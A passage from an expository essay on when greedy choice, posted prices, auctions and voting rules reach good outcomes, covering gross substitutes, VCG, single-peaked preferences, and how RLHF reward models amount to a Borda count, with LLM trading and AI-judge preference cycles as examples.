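These definitions need to require success at all prices, because a greedy agent can succeed without costs by coincidence. Suppose that b and c together are worth 6.5. With a limit of two items and no costs, a greedy agent still gets 7, the best possible value. But the totals are now 11.5, 11 and 11, so the triple condition fails, and greedy choice must fail at some prices. If a costs 0.9 and the other items are free, a is still the best first pick, with a net value of 4.1, but it leads to a final value of 6.1, while b and c together would have given 6.5. Under gross substitutes, the agreement is structural. Price changes cannot break the triple condition because each total contains every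 item exactly once, so all three totals shift equally.

The proof that greedy choice works resembles the argument for matroids. Suppose a best set of a given size contains all the agent's picks so far but not its next pick, x. The triple condition implies that x can replace some later item y in that set, and the loss is at most the amount by which y would have added more than x at this step. But the agent picked x because no item would have added more, so there is no loss. Repeating the argument gives a best set that contains all of the agent's picks. Submodularity then ensures the agent does not stop too early, because each further item adds no more than the one before.

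*Demand-Flow of Agents with Gross-Substitute Valuations* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) proves that under gross substitutes, every best set of one size is part of some best set of each larger size, so the agent never has to undo a pick. This fails in the first valuation, where the best single item is a but the only best pair leaves it out.

*On the Construction of Substitutes* (Balkanski and Paes Leme, 2018) explains how matroids, gross substitutes and submodularity are related. Every matroid has a rank function, which gives the size of the largest permitted set inside any collection of items. These rank functions are exactly the gross substitutes valuations in which the empty set is worth 0 and adding an item always increases the value by either 0 or 1. All gross substitutes valuations are submodular, but not all submodular valuations satisfy gross substitutes, as the first valuation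 shows.

The triple condition is useful as a domain restriction because a designer can check it without first finding the best set, but checking every case soon becomes impractical. Each case pairs three items with a set of earlier choices, and the number of cases grows from 40 for five items to about 149 million for 20. It is easier to recognise a kind of valuation that always satisfies the condition. Examples include fixed item values that add up, the value of the best item in a set, and the value of the best assignment of workers to posts when each worker can fill only one post.

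A weighted sum of valuations that satisfy gross substitutes may not satisfy it, as an example adapted from Paes Leme shows. Three reviewers each value any single item at 1 and all three items together at 2. They also value most pairs at 2, but each regards one pair as duplicates worth only 1 together. That pair is b and c for the first reviewer, a and c for the second, and a and b for the third. Each reviewer's valuation satisfies gross substitutes. If a designer gives their scores weights of 1, 2 and 3, every single item is worth 6, while a and b are worth 9 together, a and c 10, and b and c 11. The triple totals are 17, 16 and 15, so the weighted score fails gross substitutes. Since the single items tie, a greedy agent with two picks may start with a, and can then reach only 10 instead of 11. By contrast, a weighted sum of submodular functions is submodular if the weights are not negative.

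### How much greedy choice can lose

Submodularity still limits the loss from greedy choice if v is also *monotone* (adding an item never lowers the value), the empty set is worth 0, and the agent may choose at most k items. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that under these conditions a greedy agent obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) give the full proof in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. At any point, adding every item in the best set would raise the agent's value to at least the optimum. The best set has at most k items, and with diminishing returns their separate contributions sum to at least the remaining gap to the optimum. At least one of them therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy pick adds at least as much. After k picks, the remaining gap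 is at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is never more than 1/e.

The guarantee is 100 per cent for one pick, 75 per cent for two and about 70 per cent for three. In the first valuation the greedy agent gets 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent, which is above the guarantee for two picks. The guarantee is also higher if returns diminish slowly. If each item keeps at least half of its stand-alone value whatever else the agent has chosen, a formula that Dutta and colleagues report gives about 79 per cent for any k.

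Some of this loss comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than the procedure. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible value. Another fast method may do better than greedy choice on particular problems, but it cannot improve on this general guarantee.

Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, isolate the part of the loss that comes from never undoing a choice. They allow unlimited computing time but require a single order of items that is good at every size. There is always an order whose first k items are worth at least 73 per cent of the best k, for every k. They also construct a problem in which no order achieves more than 80 per cent at every size. In the first valuation, even an agent with perfect foresight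 could not have the best set at both size one and size two, because starting with a gives at most 7 out of 8 at size two and starting with b gives only 4 out of 5 at size one.

More complicated limits lower the greedy guarantee. Under a general matroid limit it falls to one half, as Dutta and colleagues note. For example, a firm has one post in each of two offices and values each language its staff speak at 1. A German speaker and a French speaker have applied to the first office, and another German speaker to the second. If the firm first hires the German speaker in the first office, the only candidate it can still hire also speaks German, so the firm covers one language instead of two. Greedy choice can lose half the value here even though the permitted hires form a matroid and the firm's valuation satisfies gross substitutes. The matroid theorem assumes fixed values, and the gross substitutes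 theorem allows prices and size limits but not every matroid limit.

### Complements

If submodularity fails too, there may be no guarantee. Suppose a printer and its cartridge are worth nothing separately and 10 together, and a book is worth 1 whatever else the buyer has. A greedy buyer who may take two items picks the book first, because neither part of the printer adds anything yet. The second pick adds nothing, leaving the buyer with 1 instead of 10. If a working printer were worth 1,000, the buyer would still end up with 1, so greedy choice can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best result.

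Greedy buying can fail in this way even without a limit on the number of items. If the printer and the cartridge cost 1 each and the book is not for sale, buying either one first would bring a net loss of 1, so a greedy buyer buys nothing, although buying both would bring a net gain of 8. Paes Leme proves that whenever submodularity fails, greedy buying fails in the same way at some prices. If two items together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, each can be priced slightly above what it adds alone. With suitable prices for everything else, a greedy buyer then stops without buying the pair, even though it would have been worth buying.

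### Approving an agent's work one step at a time

A supervisor applying the greedy standard approves a step only if no alternative would add more at that moment. In the first valuation with two picks, this supervisor approves a, which is the best single item, and then b, which adds as much as any alternative. Both steps pass, but the result is 1 below the best possible. Picking a was the error, but the supervisor could have noticed it only by considering what b and c are worth together. Approving each step on its immediate value is sufficient only where early choices do not rule out valuable combinations.

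Software often contains complements, which are changes that help only when made together. To switch to a new message format, a coding agent may need to change both the program that sends messages and the program that reads them. Either change on its own breaks the system, so a supervisor who approves only immediate improvements will reject both, even if the new format is much better.

One remedy is to let the agent revise its choices. Under gross substitutes, an agent can start from any set and make any single addition, removal or swap that improves the result. When no such change remains, it has a best set. The supervisor then only has to require that the agent keep making improvements, not necessarily the best ones, until none is left. Swaps also help an agent that has chosen a and b in the first valuation with two picks, since replacing a with c raises the value from 7 to 8. Single swaps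 don't help the coding agent, which has to make two changes at once.

The supervisor could instead review both of the coding agent's changes as one step. This removes the trap, but Balkanski and Paes Leme note that grouping items does not always preserve gross substitutes. Suppose an agent needs any two of four interchangeable data sources, so that one is worth 1 and two or more are worth 2. Two of the sources cost 0.4 each and the other two cost 0.5 each. A greedy agent buys the two cheaper ones for a net gain of 1.2. If the supervisor bundles the two more expensive sources into a single purchase, the agent buys the bundle first, because its net gain is 1 and that of either cheaper source is 0.6. The agent then stops, 0.2 short of the best result. How a supervisor divides the work into steps can therefore determine whether approving each step is enough to produce the best overall result.

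The supervisor could also judge a step by what it makes possible later. *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (2019), a survey, discusses moving sensors whose total coverage depends on the order in which an operator activates them. Dynamic programming finds the best order by valuing each action together with the best continuation after it. The supervisor in the first valuation would then reject *a* as the first of two picks, because *a* leads to at most 7 while *b* can lead to 8. But this requires knowing the best continuation from every position, and there can be far too many positions to calculate them all.

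## When do prices lead self-interested bidders to an efficient allocation?

In a market with posted prices, each buyer's procedural objective is to choose the goods whose total value to them most exceeds the total price. Nobody has to work out the best overall division of the goods. The outcome objective J is welfare, defined here as the total value that buyers place on what they receive. Payments cancel out because the seller gains whatever the buyer pays. Value means willingness to pay, so people with more money can count for more.

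A *Walrasian equilibrium* consists of prices and an allocation at which every buyer gets a favourite bundle at those prices and every unsold item has a price of zero. According to the first welfare theorem, every such equilibrium maximises welfare, which is the buyers' total value for their bundles. At the equilibrium prices, each buyer's value minus price is at least as high for their equilibrium bundle as for their bundle in any other allocation, so the same is true of the total across buyers. Because unsold items have a price of zero, the equilibrium bundles together cost as much as all the goods, and no other allocation can cost more. The equilibrium bundles must therefore have at least as high a total value as those in any other allocation.

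In his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2020) calls the theorem's conditions deeply unrealistic. The theorem requires that nobody's consumption or production directly affects others and that no firm can influence the prices of what it sells. It also assumes that an equilibrium exists. If goods are indivisible, whether one exists depends on what buyers want.

### An auction that finds the prices

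Kelso and Crawford's 1982 paper on gross substitutes also described a procedure for finding equilibrium prices. All prices start at zero. The auctioneer asks bidders in turn which items they would like to add to those they hold, at each item's current price plus a small increment. The bidder gets those items, even if somebody else was holding them, and their prices rise by the increment. Bidders cannot give items back, and the auction ends when nobody wants to add anything.

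Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for two nights on a telescope. Ann values Monday at 10, Tuesday at 9 and both nights at 12. Ben values Monday at 9, Tuesday at 3 and both at 12. With an increment of 1, the auction runs as follows:

| Step | Choice | Price of Monday | Price of Tuesday | Ann holds | Ben holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann takes both | 1 | 1 | Both | Nothing |
| 2 | Ben takes both | 2 | 2 | Nothing | Both |
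| 3 | Ann takes Monday | 3 | 2 | Monday | Tuesday |
| 4 | Ben takes Monday | 4 | 2 | Nothing | Both |
| 5 | Ann takes Tuesday | 4 | 3 | Tuesday | Monday |

Monday would now cost Ann 5 but add only 3 to her value, and Tuesday would cost Ben 4 but also add only 3. Neither bids again, so the auction ends with a welfare of 18. This is the highest possible, since the opposite split would give 13 and giving both nights to either bidder would give 12. Neither bidder knew the other's values, and the auctioneer never compared the allocations.

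The gross substitutes condition matters whenever a bidder loses an item. After step 3, Ben has lost Monday and is left with Tuesday, which he cannot return. Under gross substitutes, he still has a favourite bundle that includes Tuesday after Monday's price rises. Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Vondrák explain in *When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (2016) that every bidder's holding is therefore always part of some bundle the bidder would choose at the prices they face. When nobody wants to add anything, each holding must itself be a favourite bundle. The bidding must eventually reach this point, because prices only rise and nobody pays more for an item than it could be worth to them.

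The increment can cause a small error, since bidders compare their own items at current prices with other items at slightly higher ones. The welfare loss is at most the increment times the number of items, which is 2 in the example, where the actual loss is zero. Brown University's *Competitive Equilibrium and Gross Substitutes* (2025), a set of lecture notes, uses ever smaller increments to prove that an exact equilibrium exists. There are only finitely many allocations, so one must keep recurring as the increment shrinks, and the prices that go with it approach equilibrium prices.

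Posting equilibrium prices may not be enough to replace the auction. At the final prices of 4 and 3, Ann would gain 6 from either night, so she might choose Monday and clash with Ben. At prices of 6 and 4, Ann strictly prefers Tuesday alone and Ben strictly prefers Monday alone, so they don't need to coordinate further. Paes Leme and Wong prove that under gross substitutes, prices with this property exist if and only if there is just one equilibrium allocation. They also show how to compute equilibrium prices from the total demand for each item at various prices, without learning what any individual buyer wants.

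### When no prices work

Suppose that Ann's observation takes two nights. She values the pair at 3 and a single night at nothing. Ben values either night at 2 and has no use for a second. The efficient allocation gives Ann both nights, for a welfare of 3 instead of 2. She will pay at most 3 for the pair, so at least one night must cost 1.5 or less. But Ben wants any night that costs less than 2. So no prices support this allocation, and by the first welfare theorem no other allocation can be an equilibrium.

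If Ann and Ben take part in the Kelso–Crawford auction anyway, Ben keeps bidding on whichever night is cheaper and Ann keeps outbidding him. Once each price reaches about 1.5, Ann can no longer make a profit. But whenever Ben takes one night, she still holds the other, which is useless to her by itself and which she must pay for in full if she stops. So she keeps bidding until Ben drops out at about 2, and she pays about 4 for a pair worth 3 to her. If she foresees this and stays away, Ben gets a night for almost nothing and welfare is 2, so the price of procedure is 1.

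Auction designers call Ann's risk the *exposure problem*. It affects the auction that Milgrom and Robert Wilson designed to sell radio spectrum in the United States, which is a close relative of the Kelso–Crawford auction. Governments worldwide have since sold over $300 billion of spectrum under some version of its rules. Milgrom proved that its outcome is approximately efficient if the licences are substitutes for every bidder and bidders treat prices as given.

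Bidders can sometimes manage without this condition. In 2006, the cable company Comcast told its bidding team to buy coverage in every major American city, or none at all if the total cost exceeded its budget, which is an extreme case of complements. Milgrom and his colleagues, who advised the company, noticed that the total amount bidders were risking tended to level off as they reached their budgets. They used this to forecast final prices early, while Comcast could still leave the auction and resell its licences at little cost. The forecast was accurate and Comcast got its package.

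Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, show that gross substitutes valuations are the largest class that both guarantees an equilibrium and includes the valuations of all buyers who, like Ben, want only one item. Yang (2015), in *On the Maximal Domain Theorem*, corrected an error in their proof and strengthened the result by showing that, for any buyer whose valuation violates gross substitutes, there is a second buyer whose valuation satisfies it such that the two have no equilibrium.

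An equilibrium can still exist when goods are complements. If Ben also needed both nights and valued the pair at 2, a price of 1.25 per night would work, since Ann would buy both and Ben neither. The earlier example had no equilibrium because the nights were complements for Ann but substitutes for Ben. Sun and Yang showed more generally in 2006 that an equilibrium exists if goods fall into two groups, such as tables and chairs, and every buyer treats goods in the same group as substitutes and goods in different groups as complements. A designer can check this condition without knowing the best allocation, but the grouping must be the same for all buyers.

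A larger market can also help. Suppose there are two identical telescopes, two buyers like Ann and two like Ben. At 1.5 per night, both Bens buy one night each. The Anns are indifferent between buying a pair and buying nothing, so one of them can take the remaining two nights. The market clears, and welfare is 7, the highest possible. With three telescopes and three buyers of each type, one night is left over at that price, but a single night matters less as the market grows. *Walrasian equilibrium in large quasi linear markets* presents large markets as an alternative to Gul and Stacchetti's restriction on preferences.

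### Payments that reward honesty

So far, bidders have answered the auctioneer honestly, but this may not be in their interest, even under gross substitutes. In an example adapted from Brown University's notes, Ann values each night at 2 and both at 4, while Ben wants one night and values it at 1.5. If both are honest, Ann gets both nights but has to outbid Ben for each, so she pays 3 and gains 1. If she pretends to want only one night, each of them gets a night for almost nothing. Ann then gains about 2, while welfare falls from 4 to 3.5.

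The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, removes this temptation. Bidders report a value for every bundle, and the auctioneer selects the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays for the loss they cause the others, which is the highest total value the others could have had without that bidder minus the value they get under the selected allocation. Ann's two nights deprive Ben of 1.5, so she pays 1.5 and gains 2.5. If she asked for only one night, she would pay nothing but gain only 2.

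Under VCG, reporting honestly is a bidder's best strategy whatever the others report. A bidder's gain equals their own true value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount that the bidder cannot influence. The bidder therefore wants the auctioneer to maximise the sum of the first two terms, which an honest report makes the auctioneer do. This argument doesn't depend on gross substitutes. When Ann needs both nights and no prices lead the bidders to an efficient allocation, VCG gives her both nights for 2, and she gains 1.

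VCG lacks much of the procedural appeal of prices because someone has to compute the allocation with the highest total value, and with 100 items there are 2¹⁰⁰ bundles to value. No ascending auction can fully replace this calculation, because none leads honest bidders to the VCG result for all gross substitutes valuations.

Complements can also reduce VCG revenue to zero. In Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, three companies bid for two spectrum licences. Company 1 needs both and would pay $2 billion for the pair. Companies 2 and 3 each want one licence and would pay $2 billion for it. VCG efficiently awards the licences to companies 2 and 3. If company 2 were absent, the other two could get at most $2 billion of value between them, which is what company 3 already gets. Company 2 therefore pays nothing, and by the same reasoning neither does company 3. The government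 earns nothing from licences worth $4 billion to the winners, although company 1 was willing to pay $2 billion for them.

This result lies outside the *core*, the set of results that no group of participants could improve on by trading among themselves. Here the government and company 1 could both do better by making their own deal. VCG still maximises welfare, so someone who cares only about total value has no reason to object to the allocation. But the low payments make the auction easy to manipulate. Suppose companies 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each, so that company 1 should win. If they both bid $2 billion, they get the licences for nothing, and welfare is $1 billion instead of $2 billion. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names.

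If company 1 instead valued each licence separately at $1 billion, companies 2 and 3 would pay $1 billion each and the result would be in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the VCG result is always in the core when goods are substitutes for every bidder. Under VCG, each bidder gains the amount by which their presence raises the highest attainable welfare. When goods are substitutes, a bidder contributes less as more bidders join, so the separate contributions of any group never sum to more than its joint contribution. This leaves the seller and the remaining bidders with at least as much as they could obtain among themselves. In the zero-revenue example, companies 2 and 3 contribute $2 billion each when counted separately, but only $2 billion jointly. VCG gives each of them $2 billion, which leaves none of the $4 billion for the seller.

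The gross substitutes condition is also necessary if the auctioneer cannot rule out bidders whose values for separate items add up. In that case, if one bidder violates the condition, there is some combination of other bidders for which the result is outside the core.

Some governments use auctions that adjust payments to keep the outcome in the core as calculated from the bids. Bidding truthfully is not always optimal in these auctions, so the bids may not reflect bidders' true values. In a simple setting, Goeree and Lien found that such an adjustment led to lower expected efficiency and revenue than VCG, and to outcomes further from the true core on average.

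### AI agents in a double auction

An efficient equilibrium may exist without traders finding it. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that people in a laboratory market could approach equilibrium even though each knew only their own value or cost. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated his experiment with language models as traders.

Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers of a single good. The buyers' maximum prices and the sellers' minimum prices each ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium is six trades at $2.00, with total gains of $7.50. Since each trader could buy or sell only one unit per round, complements could not arise.

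The market was a *double auction*, in which both buyers and sellers make offers, as on most stock exchanges. At each turn, the program picked an agent at random from those that had not yet traded. The agent could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other side. The agents could see past offers and had instructions to maximise their profit. Each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns, and the researchers ran ten markets with each model.

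| Traders | Trades, rounds 1 and 5 | Average price, rounds 1 and 5 | Price dispersion, rounds 1 and 5 | Share of possible gains, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.1 | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.5 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5, 6 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | Not reported |

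Price dispersion measures how far prices typically were from $2.00. Among people it fell to 3.5 per cent by the last round, while the best model reached only 11.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose markets moved fairly steadily towards equilibrium. GPT-5.4 did worst, and in the fourth round its agents achieved only 36 per cent of the possible gains, or $2.70 out of $7.50. The evidence that people did better comes mainly from prices, because the comparison doesn't include the gains Smith's traders achieved.

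Most of the agents' offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed, and many rounds ended before they could trade. Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but a slow market still loses gains from trade in the meantime. They also caution that the results don't show that larger models trade worse, because they did not design the experiment to test model size.

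In this experiment, agents that were not colluding often failed to reach the competitive price. This complicates the search for collusion among AI agents. Some researchers treat prices above the competitive level, or repeated one-cent undercutting, as signs of collusion, which assumes that agents would otherwise reach the competitive price.

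## When do voting rules give good collective choices, and does AI preference data fit the conditions?

Auctions can use payments to make honesty worthwhile, but voting rules usually can't. The procedural objective is a rule that treats people's preferences fairly and gives nobody a reason to misreport them. The outcome objective may be welfare, or only that no majority prefers another option.

### Two impossibility theorems

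A natural procedure is to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail with three people and three colours. Ana ranks them red, blue, green from best to worst, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, so whichever colour is chosen, a majority prefers a different one.

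Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any combination of individual rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. The rule cannot then meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two options (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
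- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that pick one winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking. Such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, only if it always picks one particular voter's favourite.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining human preferences, presents limits on which rankings may occur as one way out of both theorems.

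### Ideal points on a line

Suppose five people have to agree on how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10, and each person likes a setting less the further it lies from their ideal on either side. These preferences are called *single-peaked*.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median ideal then beats every rival in a majority vote, as *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts. The median here is 3. The people at 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to any higher setting, which would be further from all of their ideals. The people at 3, 7 and 10 prefer it to any lower setting for the same reason. An option that beats every other option in one-on-one majority votes is called a *Condorcet winner*.

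Single-peakedness also rules out cycles when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between two options. Preferences restricted to any three options are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two, which prevents a cycle among them. Majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except that it handle every possible combination of rankings.

Choosing the median is strategyproof too. The person at 7 would like a higher setting than 3, but claiming an ideal of 10 wouldn't move the median, because they are already above it. They can move it only by claiming an ideal below 3, which would lower it. If the group used the mean, the same exaggeration would raise the result from 4.6 to 5.2.

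In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) identified all the rules with this property that ask people only for their ideal points. If a rule is strategyproof, treats voters alike and is Pareto efficient, it takes the median of the voters' ideal points and a smaller number of fixed ballots, which stay the same however people vote. With fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, the median of all nine ballots is 4. Voters still gain nothing by exaggerating, for the same reason as before.

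| Rule | Setting | Total distance from ideals | Total squared distance | Beats every rival | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | 14 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Median with four fixed ballots | 4 | 15 | 59 | No | Yes |
| Mean | 4.6 | 15.6 | 57.2 | No | No |

The median also maximises welfare if everyone loses one unit of utility for each point of distance from their ideal, because any move away from 3 takes at least three people further from their ideals and brings at most two closer. If the loss is the square of the distance, the mean maximises welfare and the median gives 12.8 units less. The fixed ballots reduce this shortfall to 1.8, but a majority would then prefer 3 to the result.

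People may also differ in how much they care. If the people at 7 and 10 lose three units per point and the others lose one, the group loses 36 units in total at the median and 24 at a setting of 7. Preferences are single-peaked in all of these cases. The condition therefore guarantees majority support and honesty, but guaranteeing maximum welfare requires a further assumption about utilities.

### More than one dimension

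Moulin observed that single-peakedness does not extend directly to two dimensions. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla now choose two settings, caution and detail. Ana's ideal is (0, 2), Bob's is (2, 0) and Carla's is (3, 3), and each prefers points at a shorter straight-line distance from their ideal. Taking the median of each setting gives (2, 2). But Ana and Bob prefer (1, 1) to (2, 2), Ana and Carla prefer (1, 2) to (1, 1), and Bob and Carla prefer (2, 2) to (1, 2). The majority preferences again form a cycle, even though each person has a single ideal and likes other points less the further they are from it.

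Part of the one-dimensional result still holds if preferences are *separable*, meaning that what a person wants on one issue does not depend on the outcome of the others. If preferences on each issue are also single-peaked, the group can take the median on each issue separately, and honesty remains the best strategy. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives a common description of such rules for one issue and for several separable ones. In the example, taking the medians gives (2, 2). The group gets honest reports, but (2, 2) does not beat every rival option.

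Voting issue by issue can leave everyone worse off than another available outcome would. Suppose three people share an app and each wants a different new feature. Each would gain 3 from their own feature and lose 1 from each of the others. Every feature loses by two votes to one, so nobody gains anything, although adding all three would leave each person 1 better off. Total welfare is 3 below the best possible, even though preferences are separable and the vote is strategyproof.

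*Single-crossing* preferences offer more. Preferences are single-crossing when the people, rather than the options, can be arranged in a line so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to one side of everyone who prefers the other. This happens, for example, when reviewers differ only in how they weigh two criteria. Suppose three reviewers give caution a weight of 0.2, 0.45 or 0.8, and give the remaining weight to helpfulness. Answer P scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for caution, Q scores 4 for both, and R scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for caution.

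| Weight on caution | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | P, Q, R |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | P, R, Q |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | R, Q, P |

These rankings are not single-peaked on any line, because single-peaked rankings of three options never put the middle one last, and here each answer comes last for someone. The majority's ranking is still P, R, Q, the same as the middle reviewer's, because in any comparison of two answers the middle reviewer and everyone on one side of them agree, and together they form a majority. If reviewers report only their weights, choosing the favourite of the reviewer with the median weight is also strategyproof.

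### Are real preferences single-peaked?

The rankings of a large group are unlikely to all fit one line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) therefore measured the largest share of a group whose rankings fit the same line. The data came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked the options before and after. The 13 issues included how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity and whether Australia should become a republic.

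The share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It rose by 13.4 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention and hardly changed on the three prominent ones. The increase averaged 14.7 points among participants who knew more about the issue afterwards and 5.2 points among the rest. Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, but List and colleagues suggest that people came to see the issue in the same terms. For example, they may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind power is clean but expensive, and gas lies in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

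Before discussion, the share on the three prominent issues averaged 0.751. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each issue had only three options. With three options and no ties, there are three possible lines, and each fits four of the six possible rankings, so the best line must fit at least two-thirds of any group.

Majority preferences can still be consistent when many people's preferences aren't single-peaked. In simulations by List and colleagues, groups closer to single-peakedness were more likely to have a Condorcet winner. Deliberation may also change which option is the Condorcet winner, as it did on eight of the 13 issues.

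### How preference training counts votes

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The standard reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here r_A and r_B are the answers' scores, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1 as t increases.

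This procedure amounts to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose people compare every pair of answers equally often and there is plenty of data. The scores that fit best then satisfy an equation for each answer A:

sum over all other answers B of σ(r_A − r_B) = sum over all other answers B of the share of people who prefer A to B

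The left side is the number of comparisons the model expects A to win, and it is larger for answers with higher scores. The right side is A's Borda count divided by the number of voters. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers may adopt this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

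Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red although a majority put blue first. The best-fitting reward model predicts that about 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but 60 per cent prefer blue.

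The trouble here comes from Borda rather than the preferences, which are single-peaked on the line green, red, blue. The median first choice is blue, but Borda does not choose the median, so single-peakedness does not help it. Borda also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because blue would win if green, which is nobody's first choice, were not an option. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of blue's supporters falsely rank green above red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

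Whether choosing red is a failure, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat it, depends on the outcome objective. If each step up a person's ranking is worth the same to everyone, red gives a welfare of 7 and blue gives 6. Blue is better if its supporters care much more about getting their first choice than about the difference between the other two, but the rankings don't show whether they do.

The link with Borda also depends on assumptions. According to Stanford's chapter, it can fail if the developer collects more comparisons of some kinds of answers than of others.

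*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) argues that even where the link holds, the size of a majority may reflect how easy a difference is to notice. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C, because C is obviously incoherent. A beats both rivals and may be the best answer. But B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to only 1.20, so the reward model scores B highest. If A's advantage over B is subtle, such as the absence of a well-hidden error, more data of the same kind will not correct the ranking.

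Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models towards a *maximal lottery* instead. This is a set of probabilities for the possible answers that no other set would beat, on average, in a majority vote. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, so the model would answer blue in the five-person example. In the cycle between Ana, Bob and Carla, each colour gets one-third. *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates this rule by training a model to give answers that people prefer to a rival model's.

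### Measured cycles

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that when there are no cycles, some set of scores reproduces every majority preference, although the Bradley–Terry scores may not, as the example with red and blue shows. They also prove that if at least three people rank the answers partly at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. The random rankings in this result can favour some answers over others, but they lack the shared structure that single-peakedness describes, so the result does not show how common cycles are among real people.

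*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but three weaker ones (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy) formed a majority cycle. A cycle among weaker models doesn't matter if the aim is only to find the best one.

Xing also found a cyclic pattern in these votes that was too strong to be sampling noise. This is a weaker finding than a majority cycle, because it means only that no single set of scores fits the sizes of the majorities. That can happen even when the majorities form no cycle, as in the example with A, B and C. A cycle between models does not imply a cycle between answers to any one question, because people who compare different pairs of models may ask different questions.

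Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of people, and these models' preferences can also be cyclic. When three models judged long answers to questions for *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), their choices violated transitivity at rates of 4.7 per cent (GPT-4o), 12.2 per cent (Llama-4) and 15.3 per cent (Gemini-2.5). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether such inconsistencies could be random noise around a single ranking, and rejected that explanation for every combination of model and dataset. For example, when gpt-oss-20b had to choose whom to sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

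In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models chose between pairs of patients, and their choices were more orderly. Each model had a Condorcet winner among the patient profiles, which was also the profile the model chose most often overall.

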